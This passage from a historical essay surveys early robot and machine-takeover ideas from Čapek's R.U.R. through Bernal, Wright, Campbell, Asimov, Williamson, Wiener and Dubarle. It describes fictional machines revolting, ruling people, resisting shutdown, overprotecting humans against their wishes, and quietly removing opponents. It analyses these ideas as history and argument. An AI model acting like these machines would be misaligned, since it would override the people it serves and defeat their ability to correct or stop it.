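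The Theatre Guild opened its New York production at the Garrick Theatre on 9 October 1922 and gave 184 performances. Basil Dean's London production opened at St Martin's Theatre on 24 April 1923. The play reached Vienna and Berlin the same year, and Paris and Tokyo in 1924.

Audiences in New York and London saw an altered version of the play that had been performed in Prague. Paul Selver translated it, and Nigel Playfair adapted his text for the stage, cutting around sixty lines, including most of Alquist's final speech. Playfair also removed Damon, one of the robots' leaders, and gave some of his lines to Radius. The London production dropped two of the managers too. Standard Ebooks calls the abridgement slight, while Bolton calls the changes "drastic and unacceptable". Bolton is closer to right about how much they affect the play's meaning.

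Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, explains that cutting Damon left the robots with one leader, Radius, a would-be tyrant who wants to be the master of human beings and thinks only of his own standing. Damon, by contrast, believes that an individual should sacrifice himself for the group, and finds under Alquist's knife that he wants to live. The ending changed too. Čapek leaves it uncertain whether the last two robots can have children, but in the New York production the robot Helena held a baby in the final scene.

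Later translators restored the missing parts. Claudia Novack-Jones published a complete version in 1989, and Štěpán Šimek translated the original 1920 edition for *R.U.R. and the Vision of Artificial Life*, which Jitka Čejková edited for MIT Press in 2024.

### From flesh to metal

English speakers adopted the word at once and changed its meaning almost as quickly. The essayist G. K. Chesterton wrote about "Robots, or mechanical men" in the *Illustrated London News* on 14 July 1923, less than three months after the London opening. (*Where Robots Come From* (Dr. Thursday, 2007), a post on a blog about Chesterton, reprints the passage.) Chesterton had just taken part in a public debate on the play, so he almost certainly knew about its vats and nerve-spinning mills. In March 1924 the director Theodore Komisarjevsky put a tin robot on stage in Paris, which Horáková considers the first. In 1928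 a metal robot called Eric appeared before the British public with the letters "R.U.R." across its chest.

Čapek kept quiet about this for years. He was finally provoked by a report that a Moscow studio had made a film in which radio-controlled robots trample the world. He doesn't name the film, but it was probably *Loss of Sensation*, whose robots also carry the letters "R.U.R." He answered in *Lidové noviny* on 9 June 1935, writing of himself in the third person. The column is available in English as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (Čapek, 1996).

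Čapek says his robots were "not mechanisms". He had been thinking of chemistry. Chemists were then discovering enzymes, hormones and vitamins, and substances that in some ways behave like living matter. Out of respect for life, he had not wanted to show anybody making a living cell in a test tube, so he imagined a different organic substance in which life might have developed if it had taken another path at the start. This substance gave the robots only a foundation for life. They would be fully alive once they acquired souls, which he admits takes "considerable inaccuracy and mysticism".

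In the same column, Čapek refuses "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that "machines could take the place of people", or that life, love or rebellion could awaken in cogwheels. He says that believing this would either overvalue mechanics unforgivably or insult life. He had meant the robots' struggle for a soul as a protest against the "mechanical superstition" of his age, and he concludes wryly that he has lost.

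Čapek, who is usually credited with the first robot uprising, thought that an uprising of machines was nonsense. But his readers had some excuse for misunderstanding him. Horáková points out that the play uses the phrase "living machine" and that the robots come off an assembly line. Domin also talks about them as equipment throughout. And Čapek drew his sharp line between chemistry and machinery in 1935, fifteen years after the play. That line is harder to find in what he wrote about slaves of iron in the spring of 1920.

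### Capitalism, war and revolution

The debate that Chesterton joined took place before a full house at St Martin's Theatre on the afternoon of 21 June 1923. The other speakers were the playwright George Bernard Shaw and Commander Kenworthy, a member of parliament. The Spectator (1923) reported that Chesterton assumed the play was about industry and capitalism. He mocked Cobden and Bright, the Victorian campaigners for free trade, as "rollicking blades" who had not known what they were committing their country to. The directors of an over-mechanised society, he said, might one day cause a "super-Robot" to produce whatever he liked and starve everybody else, and the people would then have to rise and remove him. Chesterton's fear was of misuse, and his version reverses the play's plot, since the humans revolt and win.

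There is good evidence that Čapek had factories in mind. In 1908 he and Josef wrote "Systém", a story in which an industrialist named Ripraton tries to re-educate human workers into perfect instruments, until they revolt. In 1922 Čapek said that the robots began as a side idea about Taylorism while he and Josef were writing the ant-heap scene of *The Insect Play*. Taylorism was the American method of timing workers' movements and removing the useless ones, and young Rossum similarly removes whatever in the human body is useless for work. After finishing the play, Čapek noticed that he had retold the Prague legend of the Golem, a man of clay brought to life to serve, except that his Golem was mass-produced in a factory.

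Horáková thinks that European audiences on the whole took the robot as a figure for people whom modern work was turning into machines, while Americans saw a descendant of Frankenstein's monster. New York critics praised the play as a "supermelodrama". She suggests that the sound of the word may have played a part, since "robot" sounds like "rob" to English speakers. The contrast is useful but a little too neat. She herself notes that the first tin robot appeared on stage in Paris and that a Prague reviewer called the play splendid kitsch. The English text published in 1923 was also subtitled "A Fantastic Melodrama", so its audiences were taking the play as its adapters presented it.

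Kenworthy saw lessons in the play about the madness of war and the need for internationalism. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, also links the play to the First World War, and describes Čapek as appalled by the slaughter that mechanical and chemical weapons had made possible. The robot armies support this reading, and so does Domin's plan for national robots, which is unlikely to have been an innocent joke in 1920. Internationalism is harder to find, since the only international movement that achieves anything in the play is the robots' own, and the war doesn't explain why births stop.

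The play appeared three years after the Russian Revolution, and the robots' manifesto, which opens with a call to the "Robots of the world", must have reminded readers of the *Communist Manifesto*. According to History-Computer, a website on the history of computing, Čapek had also watched striking textile workers march through Úpice, the town where he grew up. But the robots are an awkward stand-in for the working class, because before their own revolt they massacre human workers who rise against them.

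Kinyon offers a narrower reading that avoids the difficulty. She compares Radius with the communist leaders Čapek criticised in his 1924 essay "Why Am I Not a Communist?", who speak for the collective and want power for themselves. She also sees in Radius an argument with the German philosopher Hegel, whose work Čapek knew. For Hegel, a master is a master only while someone else recognises him as one. Radius wants to be master over people, but once all but one of them are dead, he has almost nobody left to rule. Kinyon's reading explains why victory does the robots so little good, but it explains the revolt itself less well. She treats the manifesto as Radius's propaganda, but it arrives by boat from overseas, and he has been on the island. The essay on communism also came four years after the play, so it may reflect how Čapek later saw Radius more than how he first conceived him.

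### Čapek's answer to the critics

Čapek replied to the London debate in the *Saturday Review*. An online guide to the play, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, quotes his complaint that he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots". Jordan quotes Čapek's summary of the plot: "The product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands." Čapek called this "the comedy of science".

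Čapek tied that comedy to two characters. Old Rossum, whose name comes from *rozum*, the Czech for reason, stands for the scientific materialism of the nineteenth century. He wants to make a man because of a "foolish and obstinate wish" to prove God unnecessary. Young Rossum is the modern scientist, who has no metaphysical worries and sees experiment only as a means to production. This is the best evidence that Čapek did mean to warn about science, but his warning is more specific than the usual phrase about science out of control. People lose control when Young Rossum finds a commercial use for what Old Rossum did out of pride, not through any failure in either man's laboratory that threatens others.

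The other half of the comedy is about truth. Čapek says that people on opposite sides, "Conservatives or Socialists, Yellows or Reds", are all "right in the plain and moral sense of the word". The passage, reproduced on the quotation site QuoteWise, seems to belong to the same reply. He asks whether social conflict might be a struggle between two, three or five equally serious truths, rather than between noble truth and "vile selfish error", as most accounts present it. He calls such a struggle the most dramatic thing in modern civilisation.

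The characters are each partly right. Domin wants to free people from work that is in fact degrading. Alquist believes that people with nothing to do deteriorate, and in the play they do. Busman says that the world wants cheap goods and that somebody will supply them. Helena pities and fears the robots, and has reason to do both. The robots have a fair complaint, since they do all the work. But each acts as if their part of the truth were the whole, and together they destroy the human race.

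Čapek may be too generous here. Domin is right about what is worth wanting but quite wrong about what will happen, so "right in the moral sense" describes his aims but not his judgement. Still, Čapek's idea explains why the play has no villain, which the other readings struggle to do. An attack on capitalism would have made Busman a worse man, and an attack on revolution would have left out the robots' closing love scene.

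The play is also hard to use as advice. According to Kinyon, Čapek said in diaries and interviews that he was unsure what the ending implied. Right after admiring Primus's humility, Alquist goes back to talking about dominion over the earth, so Primus, the new Adam, may repeat the old one's mistakes.

### How far the play is a forecast

Čapek would have said that the play was not a forecast about machines. His view deserves to be taken seriously because an author can settle what he meant, but he can't decide whether his reasons also apply to something he was not thinking of. One way to find out is to imagine the robots made of steel instead of flesh and see which steps of the story still work.

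The play's commercial warnings apply whatever the robots are made of. Firms will buy cheap labour, governments will buy obedient soldiers, and people who have stopped doing their own work will find it hard to start again. Čapek had written in 1920 that machines were already replacing slaves, so when he denied in 1935 that machines could "take the place of people", he presumably meant as living beings, not as workers. Bolton thinks the play has aged best in its sense of how commercial logic and scientific confidence reinforce each other. He quotes Gall's remark that every industrialist is ordering robots as if there were no tomorrow.

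The revolt applies less well to metal machines, because it depends on Gall's changes to the robots' physiology, and steel has no physiology. Anybody who wants to predict a revolt of machines needs another explanation of how a machine would come to have aims of its own. The play offers none, and Butler had not offered one either. Čapek left it out knowingly, because he thought no such explanation was possible.

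The scientists in the MIT Press volume mostly take Čapek's chemistry literally. Čejková herself studies droplets of decanol, an oily alcohol, which can move towards food, avoid poisons and find their way out of a maze. She calls them "liquid robots". They are probably closer to what old Rossum found than any motorised machine is, and nobody is afraid of them. One contributor, the science writer George Musser, asks whether we want to be "the minority species in our own homes", but he is referring to the microchips in cars and kitchen appliances. Bolton complains that the contributors say little about the pride of people who set out to make life, a prominent theme in the play. Several are more concerned with how human beings ought to treat robots once they exist, which is Helena's question when she first arrives.

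## Machine successors in essays and fiction, 1923–1947

Čapek thought nobody could explain how a machine might come to want anything, and most of the writers who followed him avoided having to explain it. Guy Dent's novel *Emperor of the If* (1926) explains why humans came to depend on machines, but not why the machines revolted. *Radium Age AI* (Glenn 2022), a survey of early science fiction, quotes a passage from the novel in which a man of the future traces the rule of machines back to poison gas. Armies could only fight from inside gas-proof machines, then civilians had to live inside machines too, and around the time of the next war people noticed "the first symptoms of revolt".

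### Bernal's brains in cylinders

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), a short book of predictions, J. D. Bernal avoided the problem by putting human minds inside the machines. Bernal, a young Marxist crystallographer at Cambridge, began by claiming that a civilised worker's limbs use nine-tenths of the energy in his food and serve mainly to get more food. He argued that someone who lives by thinking would do better without them.

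In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), J. D. Bernal tells a "fable" about an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck and must lose either his body or his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive with a supply of fresh blood, as experimenters had already done with a dog, and connect its nerves to electrical apparatus. If the result is bearable, other people follow, and living this way may become the usual second half of life. A person would first spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years on dancing, poetry and love-making. Surgery would then turn him into a brain in a short, rigid cylinder, with jointed appendages like a crustacean's and a life expectancy of three hundred years or perhaps a thousand.

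After that the brains connect to each other by wireless and form compound minds that outlive their members. Synthetic parts gradually replace the brain cells, and by the end at most "some curious relic" of the original human stock remains. The machines in this account don't rebel, because any wishes they have came from the human brains in them. Bernal also expects people to make artificial life, but he thinks they will use it as a servant and let it evolve freely only in experiments.

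He argues for the operation less fully than he describes it. He raises the obvious objection that an unaltered person could work very responsive machines from outside. He replies that the body must become the limit on progress "sooner or later", and declares that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end". But he doesn't name any task that would require a wired brain rather than a person with good equipment.

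Bernal gives this whole scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance". He thinks perhaps a tenth of the world's population would take part, mostly scientists and technicians, and he describes how they might separate from the rest. Governments come to rely on scientific advice. Scientific corporations acquire their own funds and run their largest experiments without consulting anyone. Psychologists learn to keep everyone else, prosperous and busy with harmless pursuits, in "a perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". If the majority ever notice that something terrifying has happened, they will be too late to act.

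He admits that two things stand in the way. Science needs workers and recruits from the general population, and scientists are attached to other people and would be shocked at the idea of abandoning them. He thinks both obstacles will weaken with time. That is hard to reconcile with his remark, a page or so earlier, that the need for outside help will be "multiplied many times" as the work advances.

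For Bernal, the fate of the unaltered majority depends on whether the altered people have left the earth. If both kinds have to share it, the better organised may be obliged "in self-defense" to reduce the numbers of the others until the others no longer seriously inconvenience them. Within a sentence, Bernal moves from self-defence to inconvenience, which are very different reasons for killing people. He doesn't mention killing, though, and may have meant limiting births, since he expects the authorities to control population. If the altered people have moved into space, the old mankind keeps the earth as "a human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants never find out, an arrangement he says should please both sides.

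Taylor and Dorin leave out the reduction and the zoo. They call Bernal's vision more symbiotic than Forster's or Čapek's, and describe one race following a natural path while another follows a technological one. This makes the split sound amicable, but in Bernal's original the majority don't choose their path, and they survive only because they are tolerated.

Bernal saw the dangers clearly, but he was not issuing a warning. He admits that he felt distaste when he imagined the bodily changes, and that his opponents may be as right as he is. He expects humanity and its successors to remain in danger however wise they become, because "knowing more and wanting more they will dare more", and he calls this daring the essential quality of life. A newspaper notice of December 1929, *The Man of the Future*, called the book "briskly dogmatic and provocative".

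### Wright and Campbell

S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" appeared in the American magazine *Weird Tales* in September 1929. Taylor and Dorin think it may be the first story in the pulp magazines about machines that reproduce and evolve. Wright's machines eventually design their own offspring, unlike Butler's, which needed human help to reproduce.

In the first of the story's three parts, a scientist tells the British Association for the Advancement of Science that machines will soon take over humanity's prerogatives. In the second, set some time after the twentieth century, intelligent machines are everywhere and children are rare. In the third, a man draws a picture, one of the few jobs machines cannot do, because it takes imagination. He fails to finish it properly and is sentenced to death. Glenn calls him one of the last humans, but according to a passage Glenn quotes, he is the last man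 alive and does not know it.

Wright describes more of the steps than Dent does. Machines replace industrial workers because of economic pressure and domestic servants because of fashion, and chauffeurs go soon after helmsmen. People come to worship machines and accept the deaths they cause. Nobody objects when planners calculate that a trial of one-way traffic will kill an extra hundred Londoners. Some people rebel, partly by continuing to have "useless unsanitary children", but the machines win, with men fighting on their side. Wright also explains the missing births, which Čapek hardly did, by having society regard children as a nuisance once machines do the work. Glenn notes that Wright was a fierce critic of birth control, and the story may owe as much to his opposition to it as to any view about machinery.

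Taylor and Dorin say that Wright presents the takeover as the inevitable next stage of evolution. He does allow that a war "sufficiently disastrous to destroy the world's machinery" could have stopped it, but the wars that came were only against peoples who had not yet adopted the new worship. Wright's attitude is bitter. The last man thinks a world of machines lacks purpose, then reflects that the universe has no consciousness either and that sentient life was "a mere outbreak of cheese-mites".

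In John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), the machines are friendly, and one of them, F-2, narrates. By 2500 they do all the work, while most people play games and fight mock battles. A few human scientists remain useful because they can jump to an idea that machines reach only by steps. Then invaders from another star sweep the earth with a green beam that kills every living thing but leaves machines unharmed. The machines try to save their makers and fail. F-2 shields two men, Roal and Trest, and then builds a being of pure force that sends the invaders home.

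Taylor and Dorin describe a peaceful coexistence that ends with the invasion, but they omit that the human population had already fallen from nearly ten billion in 2100 to two million in 2500, a ratio of five thousand to one. Campbell gives no reason for the decline. If it had continued at the same rate, humanity would have died out about seven centuries later even without the invasion.

They also omit an episode in which a machine loses control of what it has made. F-2's first being of force, a glowing ball about a foot across, tells F-2 that things made of matter are "inefficient", says it can exist quite alone, and fires. F-2 dodges and destroys the ball with a beam from the huge power plant that produced it. F-2 then makes a second ball, which is benevolent, but Campbell never explains what F-2 did differently. The second ball says the first attempt came near to "destroying all things",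 and F-2 seems to have survived because it had the bigger weapon while the first ball was still small.

F-2 had treated its own maker, F-1, hardly any better. F-1 burned out its generators building F-2, which decided that a repair was not worth the trouble because "my type is better", and took F-1 apart. If efficiency is the standard, each kind of machine is disposable once the next exists. People escape this treatment only because Campbell stipulates that machines "are designed to help and cooperate". Roal calls man a parasite that nature has now removed, and a note at the end adds that "machines are indeed better than man". Campbell was twenty-two when the story came out, and he may have enjoyed shocking his readers.

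### Sorting by outcome and sorting by argument

Taylor and Dorin classify these works by what happens to people. In some, machines displace humanity as the dominant intelligent species, and a few authors treat the machines as humanity's heirs. In others, people become servants of machines. Taylor and Dorin include Wright in this group, along with Laurence Manning's "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933), in which alien robots laugh at the human belief that people are the masters. In others, human bodies either wither from disuse or gain new powers from machinery. Finally, humans and machines may separate, or humanity may divide, as in Bernal.

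It is a useful overview, but it does not separate authors who give reasons for an outcome from those who only picture it. Bernal gives reasons, lists obstacles and states odds. Wright is in between, since his economic steps are plausible but he does not explain his machines' victory. Campbell's story gives no reason to expect human extinction unless one expects an invasion, although it contains a worrying idea about machines that build better machines. Several of these writers were borrowing from Butler or from each other, so the number of stories with the same ending is weak evidence of how likely that ending is.

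### Asimov's Three Laws

Campbell became editor of *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1937, and one of his young contributors was Isaac Asimov, a chemistry student in New York. Asimov had read too many stories like *R.U.R.*, in which robots destroy their makers. In the introduction to his collection *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he objected that such stories teach that some knowledge is too dangerous to have. He agreed that knowledge brings dangers, but thought people should use more knowledge to guard against them. Knives have handles and electric wires have insulation, he argued, so engineers will build safeguards into robots too. In the anthology *Robots*, Asimov places robots in the same practical tradition, which he traces from a mechanical duck of 1738 through punched cards to the computer.

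The safeguards in his stories are the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first stated in full in "Runaround" (1942). Asimov credited Campbell with putting them into words, and Campbell replied that they were already there in Asimov's stories. In paraphrase:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
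3. A robot must protect itself, unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

"Runaround" is about a robot that fails without breaking any of the Three Laws. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are on Mercury, where the equipment that protects their station from the sun needs selenium. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Hours later Speedy is still circling the pool, babbling scraps of Gilbert and Sullivan.

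Powell works out why. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law pushes Speedy towards the pool only weakly. But Speedy is an expensive model, and the manufacturer has strengthened his Third Law. There is a danger near the pool, probably carbon monoxide, which would attack his iron body. The order pushes him equally hard everywhere, while self-preservation pushes back harder as he gets closer. He circles at the distance where the two are equal, because self-preservation drives him back if he goes nearer and the order sends him in again if he goes further away.

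The engineers try to drive Speedy home by making more carbon monoxide, but this only moves the balance point, and he settles into a new circle. Ordinary commands also fail, so Powell walks out into sunlight that will soon kill him. Because the First Law outweighs the other two, Speedy rescues him. The engineers then send Speedy to a different pool with an emphatic order, and he returns in under an hour.

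The story supports Asimov's objection up to a point. Speedy has no grudge, the men can reason about him as they would about a faulty circuit, and the First Law works when they need it. But the manufacturer and Donovan each make a sensible choice, and together these choices nearly kill two people. Nobody has told Speedy that lives depend on the selenium, so the First Law does not affect his behavior until Powell puts himself in danger where Speedy can see him.

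Asimov's comparison with knives also assumes that whoever pays for robots wants them harmless, but the governments in Čapek's play wanted soldiers. Asimov tested this assumption in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), in which a government project has robots built without the second half of the First Law, because ordinary robots keep dragging scientists away from brief, tolerable doses of radiation. His robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, points out that a modified robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

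### Williamson's humanoids

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" is about what happens if a safeguard against dangerous machines works. It appeared in *Astounding* in 1947, and Silverberg later reprinted it in *Men and Machines*. Sleek black robots called humanoids arrive in a small American town and offer their services. Their one rule is to serve and obey, and to guard men from harm. A man named Sledge wrote the rule on a distant planet, after his own discoveries had led to a war that destroyed its people. He wanted machines that could never become weapons, so he made sure that nobody could alter the rule.

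The humanoids follow their rule to serve people and guard them from harm. Almost anything a person does carries some risk, so guarding people means stopping them from doing things. The humanoids take over driving, cooking and shaving, put away tools, and fit doors that human hands cannot open. They do every job better than people can, so nobody gets worse service, but the rule gives no weight to a person's wish to do something for himself.

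The humanoids also count unhappiness as harm, and treat it with a drug, or with brain surgery if the drug fails. They have to stop anyone who tries to switch them off, because that would leave the whole human race unguarded. Sledge tries, from a great distance, to destroy the machine that controls them, and fails. The humanoids operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful, believing that his memory of inventing them was a delusion. His friend Underhill, who used to sell rival robots and has lost his business, has nothing left to do but sit with his hands folded. He assures the humanoids that he is perfectly happy so that they won't operate on him too.

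The rule includes "obey", but that word has little force once an order would expose somebody to harm. Asimov's laws also rank obedience below preventing harm. His First Law forbids a robot to stand by while a person comes to harm, so a robot that took a broad enough view of harm could confiscate razors, even against orders, without breaking it. Asimov's robot Speedy is safe to live with partly because he notices only large and immediate dangers. Norbert Wiener soon argued more generally that a machine may grant a wish too literally.

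The humanoids' care kills nobody, but it may be the clearest case in these stories of humanity permanently losing its prospects. People began to depend on the humanoids through free trials and can no longer refuse their care. In Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), which Taylor and Dorin also summarise, a machine that looks after everyone decides that its care is ruining them and leaves the planet. The humanoids could never decide to leave, because that would expose people to harm.

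Williamson assumes a good deal without justifying it, including that no one can beat the machines and that their inventor never thought to define harm. But a reader who accepts these assumptions can check each later step against the rule, which makes the story closer to an argument than anything in Wright or Campbell. Williamson later connected the story with the mood just after the atomic bomb, when he felt that well-intentioned inventions might turn out disastrously.

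Asimov imagined a rather similar world three years later, in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), but was less sure that it was a disaster. Four Machines manage the world's economy and quietly arrange for people who oppose them to lose their positions, reasoning that harm to the Machines would harm humanity. The head of the world government finds this horrible, but Susan Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful.

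## Norbert Wiener and Edmund Berkeley on controlling the new machines, 1947–1951

While Asimov was writing about imaginary machines, Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was working on real ones. During the Second World War he studied how to aim anti-aircraft guns. A gunner has to fire at the place where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives, but the pilot swerves to avoid being hit. Wiener tried to predict the swerves statistically from the aircraft's path so far. The work helped convince him that such machines and living nervous systems both depend on feedback, in which a system measures the result of its own action, compares it with the intended result, and uses the difference to correct itself. A thermostat works this way, and so does a person who watches their hand while reaching for a pencil. In the article *Cybernetics*,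 Wiener (1948) explains that he named the new science after the Greek word for a steersman. The word "governor", used for the device that regulated steam engines in Butler's day, comes from the same Greek word by way of Latin.

In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed a letter in which Wiener refused to send one of his wartime papers to a researcher working on guided missiles. Over the next four years he warned the public that machines would put people out of work and that rulers would use them to control populations. His third warning, the only one about machines acting against their owners' wishes, was that machines might carry out orders too literally or learn to act against them.

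### Labour that nobody will buy

Wiener set out the danger to employment in the introduction he wrote in Mexico City in November 1947 for his book *Cybernetics* (1948). The numbers a computer takes in can be readings from thermometers and photocells, and the numbers it gives out can open valves and start motors, so a computer could run a factory with hardly anybody in it. Wiener thought this would take only as much engineering effort as had gone into radar during the war.

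Wiener argues that the first industrial revolution devalued the human arm, since an American labourer cannot live on any wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expects the second to devalue the human brain in the same way, at least for simple and routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators may survive it, as skilled carpenters survived the first, but the average person will have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

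The argument is that once a machine costs less than keeping a person alive, a worker cannot save his job by accepting less pay, because he would starve before he undercut it. Wiener put this more bluntly in "The Machine Age", an essay he wrote for the *New York Times* in 1949. The newspaper did not print it at the time, and according to Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener* (2013), an independent scholar found it in the MIT archives in 2012. The blog post *More On Robots And Humans* (2013) quotes the essay's prediction that the routine factory employee will be "not worth hiring at any price".

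On 30 April 1951, fifteen days before Turing spoke on the BBC, Wiener gave a BBC radio talk called "The New Industrial Revolution". According to the transcript quoted in Jones (2016), *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, he expected the price of the new machines to fall to perhaps hundreds of pounds, which he said was the price "of the single labourer" and not of a whole factory of them. He presumably meant a labourer's pay for a year. A male manual worker in Britain then earned about £400 a year, so a machine that cost £500 and lasted five years would cost £100 a year, a quarter of his pay, before power and repairs. Busman does the same sum in *R.U.R.* when he tells Helena what a robot costs to run.

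Wiener was far off about the price of a computer, which cost tens of thousands of pounds in 1951 and did not fall to hundreds until the microprocessors of the 1970s. He was also wrong about how soon the crisis would come. In August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers, that he expected a critical situation within ten to twenty years. In 1969, less than 4% of American workers were unemployed.

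Bad timing doesn't refute Wiener's argument, but a more direct objection is that steam shovels put diggers out of work and the diggers' children found other jobs. Wiener's distinction between the arm and the brain implies an answer. People who could no longer sell their strength could still sell simple judgement, by minding a machine or sorting letters, and the second revolution takes away that market too. This is a good reason not to rely on the precedent, but it assumes that ordinary people have only strength and routine decisions to sell. It leaves out nursing the sick, looking after children, and the many manual jobs that involve handling objects of varying shapes.

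Wiener said that automatic machinery turned the dominance of machines that Butler had imagined into "a most immediate and non-metaphorical problem", although mass unemployment is not a takeover and he didn't claim that it was. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a book for general readers that he revised in 1954, he calls the automatic machine the economic equivalent of a slave, and argues that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. The workers in this account lose their bargaining power, because a strike achieves little when the employer no longer needs the strikers, but they are not ruled by machines. In his BBC talk, Wiener described factories that would make a few people a quick fortune while their former employees had no jobs, and called this "not a socially safe situation". Jones knows of no other BBC speaker of the period who saw that computers might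 raise social problems.

Wiener's remedy was a society built on values other than buying and selling, which he admitted would take planning and struggle. He explained the danger to union officials, who listened sympathetically, but he thought they were unprepared for questions larger than wages and working conditions. He also expected resistance from industrialists, whose propaganda, he said, held that a new industrial process was no business of the government and should be left to whoever wanted to invest in it. He did not think scientists could suppress the technology, because if the scrupulous ones gave it up, the most irresponsible engineers would develop it. He believed that he and his colleagues could only hand it over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". Some of them hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh the power they were giving to the unscrupulous, but Wiener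 called this "a very slight hope".

### Dubarle's governing machine

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, a few weeks after the book came out. His review, headlined "Towards the governing machine…", described how unscrupulous people might use its ideas. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, calls this vision a dystopia at the birth of computing. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group opposed to modern technology, republished the whole review in *Règne machinal* (2021).

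Dubarle thought that the new calculating machines probably mattered more than the atomic bomb. He began with existing or foreseeable machines, such as the predictor that aims anti-aircraft guns, a machine to run a postal cheque office, and a machine that plays chess better than the average player. Each gathers information about a definite problem and works out what is true or what to do. He then asked whether a machine could do the same for a whole country. It would collect facts about production and markets, take account of the average psychology of the population and the measures open to the government, and calculate what would probably happen next.

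The gun predictor works with merely probable predictions of an aircraft's flight under fire, and Dubarle notes that predictions of human affairs are also only probable. He points to the chess machine as a sign that a machine could choose the best measure too. He compares government to the games analysed by the mathematician John von Neumann, in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. Government is a game with a great many players and incomplete rules. A state with a governing machine would be the shrewdest player in every part of it, and the only one able to coordinate all the parts. By playing well, and without violence, it could leave every other player with a choice between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan.

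A factory owner who dislikes the plan, for example, might try to raise his prices, change suppliers or borrow abroad. If the state has foreseen each move and prepared a reply that leaves him worse off, he will follow the plan without being arrested because it is his best remaining option.

Dubarle did not think such a machine was close. The amount of information was one obstacle, but he gave more weight to the way the rules of human games change during play, partly because people react to the results so far. His example is the American presidential election of the previous month, which Harry Truman won although the Gallup poll had predicted that he would lose. The example is weaker than he supposed, because the pollsters had stopped interviewing well before election day. Some voters probably did change their minds, but the polls could have missed a late change that a governing machine, still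 collecting information, would catch.

Dubarle saw only two ways to make people predictable enough for the machine to work. Either most of them would have to be unaware of the game, so that the informed players could exploit them, or they would have to agree to leave the decisions to one or a few privileged leaders. He feared a world city in which the "statistical happiness" of the masses depended on deliberate injustice, and which would be worse than hell for anyone who saw it clearly. He suggested that the cyberneticists recruit some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

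Wiener discusses the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He does not fear that the governing machine might seize control of humanity on its own, because it is far too crude to have anything like a person's independent purposes. He writes that such machines are "helpless by themselves", but that some people may use them to increase their power over the rest. He adds that leaders may also govern without the machine, by methods as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. He agrees with the reviewer about the anthropologists and the philosopher.

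Dubarle had hardly suggested that the machine would act on its own, so Wiener was mostly agreeing with him. They differed more over game theory. Wiener had already argued, in the last chapter of *Cybernetics*, that von Neumann's perfectly intelligent and perfectly ruthless player was "an abstraction and a perversion of the facts". Most people, in his view, are neither, and those who manipulate them for profit or votes study them with opinion polls and audience ratings. Wiener was relieved that the manipulators were not yet very good at it. If he was right, a ruler would only need to know what most people usually fall for, which is much easier than solving the game of society.

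Dubarle and Wiener both described misuse, as Chesterton had when he imagined an industrial "super-Robot". But Chesterton thought the people would rise and remove the tyrant. Under Dubarle's machine, they might never agree on who had wronged them, since each would have chosen cooperation for himself. Wiener thought people were safe for the time being because no machine in 1950 could take account of the great range of things human beings might do. This protection would shrink as machines improved.

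### The monkey's paw and the genie

Wiener's third warning is about machines that make decisions, and he often explained it with fairy tales. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he reminds readers of the lessons they learned from these stories as children. Anyone who finds a genie in a bottle should leave it there. The fisherman who asks heaven for too many favours on his wife's behalf ends up where he began. A person with three wishes must be very careful what he wishes for.

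Wiener's favourite example was a horror story, Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw* (1902). A soldier back from India shows Mr and Mrs White a dried monkey's paw that grants its owner three wishes. White can't think of anything he lacks, so his son Herbert suggests two hundred pounds, which would pay off the house. White wishes for the money. The next day a man from the factory where Herbert works tells the couple that machinery has killed their son. The firm admits no liability but offers them two hundred pounds.

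White has his money, and nothing in his wish ruled out getting it through his son Herbert's death. He mentioned only the sum because another person would have known what else he cared about. A friend asked to find two hundred pounds would know not to kill Herbert for it. The paw lacks that background, so it grants the wish without regard for his son's life.

More careful wording would protect White only from the dangers he had thought of. About ten days after the accident, for example, his wife makes him use his second wish to bring Herbert back to life, and he doesn't specify in what condition. When somebody knocks at the door that night, White is terrified of what his wife will find there. He uses his third and last wish to undo the second before she can draw the bolt, and when she opens the door, the road outside is empty.

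The story exaggerates how often a literal-minded servant would do harm. A holy man put the spell on the paw to show that people who interfere with fate will regret it, so the paw seems to grant wishes in the cruellest way. A machine has no such motive, and most ways of getting two hundred pounds kill nobody. But the story's point doesn't depend on malice. A machine that gives no weight to Herbert's life will not try to kill him, but it will not try to keep him alive either, and it may well use a fatal method if that is the quickest. In Williamson's 1947 story, the humanoids do great damage by following a rule, without any malice.

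A computer takes its instructions just as literally. In a May 1951 talk that Jones quotes, the mathematician Douglas Hartree told BBC listeners that the machine carries out the programmer's instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking", and that they should not imagine it could think for itself. Wiener had described such machines in much the same way in his 1950 book, but he found this alarming. He wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will be "completely literal-minded", and that people should not let it decide their conduct until they have examined the rules it acts on.

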